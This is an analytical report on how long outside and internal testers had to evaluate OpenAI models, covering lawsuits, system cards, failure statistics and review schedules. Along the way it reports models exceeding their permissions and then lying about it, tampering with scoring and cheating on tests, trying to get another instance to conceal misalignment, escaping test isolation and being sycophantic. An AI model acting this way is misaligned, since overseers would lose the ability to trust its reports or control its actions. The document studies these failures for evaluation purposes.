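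Both 2026 complaints claim more than the press reported. They attribute the party remark to an employee, but the Post described its source only as a person familiar with the matter. They say that OpenAI planned months of tests and then cut them to a week, but neither the Post nor Fortune reported such a plan. Red-teaming had been under way since March, so the week can only refer to part of the safety work. The complaints also say that Altman personally overruled the safety team, whereas Fortune's source said that Murati refused the extra time. She may have been passing on his decision, but Fortune did not report that.

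A complaint sets out what the plaintiffs hope to prove, so repeating the claim in several complaints does not make it better supported. In the Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, the allegations outside the family's own knowledge rest on "information and belief", including the allegation that employees whom the plaintiffs cannot yet name overrode recommendations to delay the launch.

According to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), the Raines' lawyers said they expected to submit evidence that the safety team had objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, had quit over it. OpenAI announced his resignation the day after the launch. But he had been absent from the company since November 2023, when he voted to remove Altman and then changed his mind, so he may have had other reasons to leave.

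The Lines complaint adds that Sutskever spent a year documenting what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", and that Murati accused Altman of telling different people opposite things. If they were right, assurances from OpenAI that depend on Altman's word deserve more caution. But neither accusation concerns how long GPT-4o was tested. Internal schedules, or sworn testimony from the people who asked for more time, would be much better evidence on that question.

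Even if the plaintiffs prove the one-week claim, they still have to connect it to the deaths. The tests OpenAI compressed were for hacking, weapons, persuasion and autonomy, and none was designed to test how the model would behave with a suicidal teenager over several months. Red-teamers covered self-harm, and Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports the allegation that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time specifically for red-teaming. That allegation is more relevant to the deaths than the claim about the catastrophic-risk tests.

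The Raines also allege that on 8 May, five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with an instruction to continue them. If so, and if the new instruction changed GPT-4o's behaviour, tests from March or April would not have covered the change. The Raines further allege that in February 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content, a change that no test before the launch could have covered.

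### Whether more time would have changed the decision

The table separates what OpenAI has conceded from what others allege.

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| The catastrophic-risk tests took one week, and the timing was squeezed | Conceded by the preparedness team member, who said the tests were complete |
| Later tests gave GPT-4o a higher persuasion rating | Conceded by OpenAI, which calls those tests flawed |
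| Safety teams asked for more time and Murati refused | Alleged by one of Fortune's unnamed sources |
| Google's conference determined the launch date | Alleged by Fortune's sources and the lawsuits; OpenAI denies it |
| OpenAI cut months of planned tests to a week | Alleged in the lawsuits |

It is unknown whether a longer review would have led OpenAI to delay the launch or use the fallback version. Longer testing of hacking and autonomy seems unlikely to have done so. GPT-4o solved 1% of the professional-level hacking challenges in OpenAI's tests, even with ten attempts at each, and none of the tasks that required it to copy itself and acquire resources. Better elicitation might have raised those scores, but METR later tested the model and found no sign of a large hidden ability.

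Persuasion is different because its rating was already borderline. If the researcher's later result was sound and had arrived before 13 May, OpenAI's own rules would have required it to add safeguards before launch. The fallback version might not have helped, since it could have been just as persuasive. If the result was flawed, as OpenAI maintains, a longer review might only have given staff time to find the flaw and launch the same model a few weeks later. OpenAI would then have settled the question before release, and the researcher could have contested the answer while it could still affect the decision.

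## Testing windows for o3 and the models that followed

After GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing, but there were similar complaints within a year. On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test the company's newest models. OpenAI was about to release o3, which works through a problem in a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Five days later, OpenAI published how long one outside group had spent on o3, so outsiders can check part of the complaint.

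### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper the tests had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. One person still testing OpenAI's models called the change "reckless" and thought the company should have been growing more cautious. Sources attributed the rush to competition from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

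Eight sources are better evidence than the three unnamed people who told the Washington Post about pressure on GPT-4o's testers, but the eight may have been describing different models and kinds of test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke under his own name, said that AI companies were "all in a rush" and that no law made them tell the public what their models could do. He had left OpenAI the year before, so his comments are informed criticism of the industry more than first-hand evidence about o3.

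Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, described a change from months to days, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Six months could be the length of the whole testing effort for GPT-4, while "days" is how long some testers had with a later model. Ten groups could each spend a few days on a model over six months. Testing time also began to shrink before o3, since the preparedness team had only a week for its tests of GPT-4o.

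The newspaper's sources also criticised what OpenAI was testing. The company had committed to checking whether someone could adapt a model for purposes such as making biological weapons. Such tests take specialised data, outside experts and fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular task. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

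The system card for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, answers part of this criticism. OpenAI tested "helpful-only" versions, which don't refuse dangerous requests the way the public versions should. On questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, the helpful-only versions scored above 20% at every stage, while the versions intended for launch consistently refused to help with operational planning. Removing refusals shows what a model already knows, but not how much better it would become with extra training in biology, and OpenAI describes no such training in its account of the biology tests. This gap matters because OpenAI wrote that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have earned o3 a high rating.

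Another criticism was that testers received checkpoints that OpenAI kept developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Whether that is good enough depends on the test. A little more training is unlikely to teach a model much new chemistry, so a late checkpoint should give a fair idea of what the final model knows. Refusals are easier to change, so a test of safeguards needs the version that customers will get. OpenAI gave the UK's AISI only an early version of o3's safeguards. OpenAI's own staff did run a last round of automated tests on the launch candidates, the versions it was preparing to release.

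OpenAI attributed the shorter tests to automation. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model and grade the answers overnight, so a shorter window does not have to mean fewer tests. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This claim is plausible for tests OpenAI had already automated, but less convincing for an outside group that has to adapt its own software to an unfamiliar model and then read through what the model did.

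### What METR and Apollo Research did with o3

OpenAI's system cards give the exact length of testing by METR, the nonprofit that had tested GPT-4o only after its text launch. In the GPT-4.5 card, dated 27 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) states that METR had access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days. METR ran what OpenAI calls "quick experiments", using software it had tuned for a different model, o1. OpenAI states that METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini for 15 days.

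METR published its o3 report on 16 April, the day the model launched, so it must have started work by 2 April, at least nine days before the Financial Times story.

METR estimated that o3 had an even chance of completing tasks about an hour and a half long, compared with around half an hour for GPT-4.5. Fifteen days were evidently also enough to find a serious fault, as METR caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts. In one task, the model was supposed to make code run faster, but in 5 of 24 runs it successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by replacing the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time.

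METR did not think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. But both system cards warn that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a fully trained model, and that testing models during development may be important. If this is right, a longer window just before launch would help, but outsiders would still start too late to test the model during development.

In both cases OpenAI also gave METR some of its own test results and helped interpret them. For GPT-4.5, METR compared these results with those of its own quick experiments, and they seemed to agree. A tester with little time can learn more this way, but it must trust the developer to report its results accurately.

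Apollo Research tested o3 for scheming, as it had GPT-4o. It found that o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 but still deceived their developers and users at times. In one test, Apollo gave the model 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent job, and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500, and when an administrator asked about this, it claimed to have stayed within the original limit. In another test, o3 promised not to use a particular tool in return for administrator rights, then used it anyway. Apollo thought that scheming was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, but that the model might mislead a user about a mistake and leave faulty code behind.

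OpenAI does not state in the o3 card how long Apollo had access to the model, or how long Pattern Labs, a security company that tested o3's hacking skills, had it. Pattern Labs found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. These findings neither support nor contradict the claim that testers had only days to test the model.

The US AI Safety Institute and the UK's AISI had early access too. The US institute tested o3's hacking and biological skills, and the British one also covered chemistry, autonomy and the early safeguards. OpenAI again gives no dates.

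OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the company's own results and decided that o3 did not reach the High threshold for biological and chemical risks, hacking or AI self-improvement.

### Why "days" and "weeks" can both be true

METR had 15 days to evaluate o3, so The Decoder's statement that testers had "just days" was not true of every tester. But METR had only seven days with GPT-4.5, which fits the Financial Times's account of recent practice well.

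Two people may give different answers about how long they had to test the same model because they received different versions. Suppose that a developer gives an outside group a checkpoint on 1 April, gives its own staff a launch candidate on 11 April, and releases the model on 16 April. By the release, the outside group has had the model for two weeks, while the staff have had five days with the version that customers are about to get. If the outside group also receives the launch candidate on 13 April, it can truthfully say that it had either two weeks or three days.

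How long testers had with the model also depended on their job. OpenAI ran automated tests of o3 throughout its training, so the staff who ran them had been seeing earlier versions for a long time. Outside testers who looked for weaknesses in how o3 handled images received several checkpoints in succession. Testers of the final safeguards could not start until those safeguards existed.

Some testing windows are counted in calendar days and others in business days. METR's seven days with GPT-4.5 contained five weekdays, the same number that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on for GPT-6 Astra. AEF-1, the voluntary standard, treats 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, as a common minimum. METR's 15 days with o3 contained ten or eleven weekdays, about half that minimum.

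A tester's deadline may also fall some days before the launch, because the developer needs time to read the findings before it makes its decision. In that case, counting the days up to the launch overstates the time available for testing.

### Which windows developers and testers have disclosed

In METR's *Evaluation reports*, the reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, like those on GPT-4.5 and o3, are dated the day OpenAI released the model. METR must have done most of the work on them before the launch, and the launch date was in effect its publication deadline. Its report on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came more than five weeks after the release. That gap does not show whether Anthropic gave METR more or less time than OpenAI did, because METR may have spent those weeks testing, writing or waiting for comments.

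METR tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's involvement. Anyone can download the models, so METR could take as long as it liked, but the public already had them during the testing.

For GPT-5, METR also received OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. OpenAI writes that it gave GPT-5's outside testers access to early checkpoints. The US and British government institutes had earlier tested o1's biological capabilities, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

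In the table, "unconfirmed" does not mean that the developer kept the figure secret, since the testers' own reports may give it.

| Model and release date | Tester | Time with the model | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Testers as a whole | Six months | Unconfirmed | Financial Times, via City AM |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week | Unconfirmed | Washington Post |
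| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | METR and Apollo | After the text launch; length unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | OpenAI's system card |
| o1, December 2024 | US and UK government institutes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | NIST |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | METR | No access through the developer | Public version | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | METR |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | OpenAI |
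| o3, 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | OpenAI |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | Apollo and Pattern Labs | Length not in the system card | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | OpenAI |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | US and UK government institutes | Before release; length not in the system card | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Before release; length unconfirmed | Early checkpoint | METR and OpenAI |
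| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | METR |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | UK AISI | Unconfirmed | Could not properly test the final safeguards | Transformer |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | SecureBio | Four business days, after agreeing on five | Unconfirmed | NPR |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | UK AISI | Limited; length unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | OpenAI's system card |

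The system cards for GPT-4.5 and o3 state how many days METR had for testing but not the date it first received each model. The testing windows for models from Google, Meta and xAI are also unconfirmed.

METR is the only tester with two known windows, and its second was about twice as long as its first. Two windows are too few to show a trend, and the two models were not equally demanding to test. OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.5 a frontier model, and it scored below o1 on most of OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests, whereas o3 did better than METR's earlier trend had predicted.

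SecureBio's window for GPT-6 Astra was one weekday shorter than METR's for GPT-4.5, but the two groups test for different risks, so they may not need the same amount of time. Testing periods at OpenAI probably shortened between GPT-4 and the models of 2024 and 2025, as both the Financial Times and the Washington Post's source on GPT-4o suggest. It is unknown whether they have lengthened or shortened since o3.

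### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has also shelved a launch because of its test results. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September the company said it had shelved the release because the model did not meet its standards for safety and alignment, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported the story.

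OpenAI meant GPT-6.1 Astra to carry out long tasks with little human help, in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex. In internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions and carried on without asking. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used external tools when doing so was unsafe. It also gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done, and behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

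The model had improved on what the company calls "model laziness", which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* explains as a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. This improvement may be connected to the faults, because a model that has learned to keep going past obstacles could also keep going when the obstacle is a limit on its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off of this kind and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work.

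The press accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI without identifying who made it. OpenAI's leadership decided to release GPT-6 Astra after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, so the same people may well have made this decision too. OpenAI researchers flagged the behaviour, and none of the accounts mentions an outside tester.

The findings may not have been the only reason. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said this agent ran on a different model, but the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped letting them use tools, until it had better precautions. That pause might have made an October launch difficult whatever the tests had found. OpenAI was also facing criticism for earlier break-ins by its agents, so releasing a model with a known tendency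 to exceed its authority would have been embarrassing.

Still, Jain's explanation is specific, and a company looking for a convenient excuse would probably not have said that its new model was more deceptive than the old one. OpenAI had a commercial reason not to say so, because the announcement came a day before its annual conference for software developers, where it had previously unveiled products.

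The case shows that a developer can let test results override a launch date. OpenAI got these findings while it could still cancel the launch, unlike the disputed persuasion result for GPT-4o, and it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The fallback plan for GPT-4o would have worked in much the same way.

OpenAI had earlier delayed GPT-4o's voice features and parts of GPT-6 Astra's release, but GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a launch that moved because the model itself did badly in tests. The case is poor evidence about testing windows because the press accounts do not mention how long the tests took or whether the testers had asked for more time.

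### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes it as the first lawsuit by a state over cyberattacks by OpenAI's models. Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October, but those suits were over harm to ChatGPT users.

Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth and rapid development before safety. He repeated the criticism in a newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. His office counts at least 80 such incidents.

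California claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports the allegation that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments ran under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. No court has yet tested the allegations.

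OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. His response does not answer the charge about priorities, since AI companies could all share a problem because they are all rushing.

Bonta's case concerns what happened during a test, when OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that was supposed to isolate them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The press accounts of the complaint mention no claim about the length of OpenAI's testing windows or about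 tests that the company cut short to meet a launch date, and the "speed" in Bonta's statement is the speed of development.

More testing time would not have solved that problem, and in the same environment it would have given the agents longer to escape. The GPT-4o and o3 complaints were about tests that ended too soon to protect the public from a released model. In the Hugging Face case, the test put the public at risk, so people needed protection while it was running, much as patients do during a clinical trial.

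The lawsuit could still produce evidence about testing windows if the court makes OpenAI hand over internal schedules and messages. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

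## What a short testing window can miss

METR had seven days to test GPT-4.5 and 15 to test o3. Whether that was long enough depends on the work involved. More computers speed up some of it, but the rest needs people or has to be done in sequence, so it takes days no matter how much a developer spends on hardware.

### Which work takes calendar time

With enough machines, a developer can run 3,000 hour-long automated tests at once and finish them all in an hour.

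Elicitation, or finding the most a model can do, is slower because each step depends on the last. Testers run the model, see where it failed, work out whether the model or their own software was at fault, change something and try again. A single long attempt is also hard to speed up. GPT-6 Astra worked for 29 hours on its browser attack, and a hundred copies working for 17 minutes each might not have found it.

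Studies with human participants can only move at the participants' pace. When OpenAI measured whether GPT-4o's voice changed people's opinions, it checked again a week later to see whether the effect had lasted. That wait alone was as long as the preparedness team's entire testing period. Expert red-teamers need time to learn how a new model behaves before they can find its less obvious weaknesses, and a developer may struggle to find more experts at a few days' notice.

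Someone also has to read what the model did. At ten minutes each, 3,000 transcripts would take one person 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. Testers can read a sample or have software pick out the suspicious ones, but they still have to examine any surprising result and then repeat the test. If a model fails once in 500 runs, for example, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 20,000 to one in 90, or the test itself could be faulty. GPT-4o's higher persuasion ratings came too late for anyone to do this follow-up before the launch.

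### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, so that one result does not affect the chance of another. The chance of a clean run is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* runs are clean is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Runs | Fails once in 100 | Fails once in 1,000 | Fails once in 100,000 |
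|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 3% |

If a tester sees no failures in *n* runs, they can rule out only failure rates above about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. After 500 runs without a failure, the model might still fail about once in every 167 runs. If the developer then changes the model, those runs are weaker evidence about the new version, and the tester may have to start again.

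The public will use the model far more often than any tester will. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries has a 0.3% chance of appearing in a test of 3,000, but it would happen about 1,000 times in a billion.

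### When extra runs add little

The formula gives too optimistic an answer if failures cluster on particular prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always makes the model fail and the rest never do. Testing 3,000 different prompts once each would reveal the fault 95% of the time. Testing 100 prompts 30 times each also takes 3,000 runs but would reveal it only about 10% of the time, because repeating a prompt adds no information. A bug in the testing software or a mistake in the grading can also make all 3,000 results wrong for the same reason.

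Even when test runs are independent, the failure rate they measure can differ from the rate in real use. Real users may ask things that the testers did not think of, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In the extreme case, a model that misbehaves only when it believes it is unobserved will never fail during testing, however many runs there are. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that in situations where models believe they are unobserved, "we are losing the ability to evaluate them".

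Jones and colleagues partly address the difference in scale by estimating how likely each test query is to produce the harmful behaviour, even if it has not yet done so. The highest of these probabilities follow a fairly regular pattern as the test set grows, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it to predict the highest probability among many more queries. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the prediction was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

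*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* takes a similar approach. The 2026 paper splits 7,725 queries, made by paraphrasing 309 originals, into a small test set and a larger set standing in for real use. Estimates from the test set were reliable forecasts for the larger set, but both sets contained the same kinds of query. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test queries resemble the ones the model will receive after launch, and they note that even data from a trial with users cannot account for changes over time. These methods can save a lot of computation when testers already know which behaviour to look for.

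### Testing until a version passes

A safety test can also pass an unsafe model. Suppose it passes one unsafe model in five. If a developer tests three unsafe versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With five versions it is 67%.

The risk that at least one version fails grows with each new version, much as the risk of a false positive grows with each interim look at a trial's data. The risk across versions grows more slowly if they are similar, because one failure may well be followed by another.

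A trial committee looks repeatedly at the same treatment, but an AI developer is supposed to change the model after it fails a test. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described this to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing. A later version may pass because the fix worked, by chance, or because the developer trained the model to pass that particular test without removing the fault.

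An outsider needs to know about any failed attempts to judge how likely it is that a model that passed is safe. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is unsafe, and that a safe model passes nine times in ten and an unsafe one passes two times in ten. If the model passes on the first attempt, there is an 18% chance that it is unsafe. If it fails twice and then passes, and the changes between attempts made no difference, the chance is 93%. An effective fix would make the pass on the third attempt much more reassuring, but the developer would need evidence other than the pass itself that the fix worked.

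Trial statisticians who analyze the data repeatedly demand stronger evidence each time, and AI testers could do the same. To keep the overall chance of passing an unsafe model at 20% across three attempts, the test would have to be strict enough that an unsafe model passes each attempt only 7% of the time. Testers could also write new questions for each attempt, so that a model could not pass by learning the old ones. Both take work, so testers who receive the repaired version two days before launch will probably have to reuse the test they already have.

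### How much more effort changes the results

Several published experiments show that a model's score can depend heavily on how hard the testers try. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, reports that METR found in 2024 much larger differences between elicitation methods than between model versions on certain tasks. The UK's AISI has more recently given similar warnings about computing budgets.

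These budgets are usually counted in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with the security company Irregular that gave models far more tokens than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not do those tasks. AISI cautions that the samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

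AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, estimated how long a hacking task the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The longest tasks need the most tokens, so they are the first that models fail to finish on a small budget. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

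More compute does not raise scores much on every test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared typical published budgets with much larger ones. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, which contains hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects. They rose by only 1.3 points on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, and by 0.3 on both a software-engineering test and a medical one. The typical budget for the software tests was already large.

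The two larger gains call for some caution. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. A model could submit up to 999 answers and receive credit if any was correct, and in half the runs the model was told after each answer whether that answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The generous scoring is more realistic for hacking than for a medical question, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

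All of these experiments varied the computing budget, so they show that tests with small budgets can understate what a model can do. They don't directly show how much a tester would gain from another week of testing. But a larger budget takes longer to use if it all goes to one continuous attempt, and testers need time to find out whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

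The result of METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended on how the testers treated cheating. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, but in some tasks the model exploited faults in the test. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. According to METR (2026), the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model evaluated with the same software.

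| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest of the three estimates is roughly the same as that for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released that February, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

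Running the same tasks more times might have narrowed the ranges, but it would not have settled which row to believe. Testers had to notice the cheating, and a hurried group that trusted the automatic scores could have reported more than 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. With more time, METR could perhaps have closed the loopholes and run those tasks again, or reworded the instructions, since it thinks the wording can affect how often a model cheats.

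METR does not blame a short window, so this is better evidence that careful scoring matters than that testing should last any particular number of days. METR still reached a conclusion about risk, judging that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities, which both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

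METR also said that if a future model showed less bad behaviour, its developer would need to know whether the model had improved or had merely learned to evade the monitoring system. No ordinary test before launch could answer this, because the answer would require deep access to the company's internal systems, not just extra days with the model.

### Whether automation makes short windows enough

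OpenAI explained its shorter tests in 2025 by saying that it had automated more of them. For some tests this is a good reason. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average hacking run cost around $10, so even 3,000 runs would cost about $30,000, which is very little for a large AI company. A developer can also run automated tests on checkpoints throughout training, so that most of the preparation is done before the final round. If the hazard is well understood and a computer can recognise it reliably, a few days may be plenty.

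Automation only shortens the work it can replace. A review might need 20 days of computation followed by ten days of human work. Making the computation 100 times faster would reduce the total from 30 days to just over ten. If the window is five days, the testers would still have to leave out about half of the human work.

Adding more machines also can't always replace a longer run. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among several shorter attempts worked best for questions that a model answers without using tools. It worked least well for tasks in which the model works in a computer environment and its actions have lasting effects, and dangerous hacking is much more like these tasks. AISI estimates that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. Automated tests will therefore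 tend to get longer as models become able to do longer tasks, unless models use tokens more efficiently or testers learn to forecast the results from runs that use fewer tokens. AISI is working on such forecasts but lists them as an open question.

Developers may reply that AI models will soon do the human work too, including improving elicitation and reading transcripts. This could shorten reviews considerably, and for routine transcripts it probably will. Automated reading is riskier when the reader is a copy of the model under test. The incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. Testers would have to check how often an automated reader misses or hides such evidence, which would take time.

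It is therefore plausible that automation makes a short testing window long enough to repeat known tests on a slightly changed model. These results give little support to that claim for a much more capable model with new abilities and new ways to cheat.

### The sycophancy update of April 2025

Extra testing time helps little if nobody looks for the fault. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

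OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's review of the update. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

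Sycophantic answers were probably common in the tests, but the automated graders had no instruction to count them, so thousands more runs would not have helped. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of runs and the test recognises it only a fraction *d* of the time, the chance of detecting it in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*. When *d* is zero, that chance is zero however large *n* is.

A longer trial with users might have made OpenAI more confident in the update. The company thinks one cause of the fault was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial also relied on measures such as these ratings, so it was likely to favour the same fault as the training.

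More time could still have helped if OpenAI had used it to investigate its testers' unease. It already had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, and they might have designed a test for that vague impression. But OpenAI does not mention a shortage of time in its account. The company had a warning before the launch and gave that warning less weight than the favourable numbers.

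OpenAI recognised the problem by 27 April, after two days of monitoring the full release, and began to withdraw the update the next day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a release over such behaviour even if its testers' judgement is the only evidence. It also plans to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before general release. That would lengthen some reviews, but would help with a fault like this one only if OpenAI asked the volunteers about more than whether they liked the answers.

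## AI safety reviews timed by compute, calendar or law

A developer can tie a safety review to something other than a launch, such as the amount of computing power used, a calendar date or the start of a training run, and some laws now set deadlines. These arrangements differ in how easily a developer could move the review after seeing the results. Unlike a blinded trial sponsor, an AI developer sees test scores throughout training, which makes a flexible timetable riskier.

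### Testing after a set increase in compute

The nearest AI equivalent of an event-driven interim analysis is a rule that requires new tests whenever effective compute grows by a set factor. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same performance from half the computing power, effective compute doubles even if the amount of computing power stays the same.

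Three companies adopted such rules in their first safety frameworks.

| Framework | Growth in effective compute that calls for tests | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | Every 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | None |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | Every 3 months of progress in fine-tuning |

Google DeepMind described its intervals as an aim. OpenAI's rule also covered major breakthroughs in algorithms.

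Testing after every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in effective compute leads to quite different schedules. If effective compute grows tenfold in a year, it doubles in 3.6 months, quadruples in 7.2 and grows sixfold in 9.3. Tests can also fall due within a single training run. Suppose the last model a developer tested took 10 units of effective compute, and the next run will use 160 units at a steady rate over 80 days. A factor of two requires tests on days 10, 20, 40 and 80, a factor of four on days 20 and 80, and a factor of six only on day 30. Even with a factor of two, no test falls due between days 40 and 80, because each test comes at twice the compute of the one before.

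A compute trigger also resembles a rule that times a trial's interim analysis by enrolment, because compute is an input from the developer, whereas a trial's events are outcomes in its patients. Reaching the trigger gives reviewers a reason to suspect that a model has become more dangerous, but no evidence that it has.

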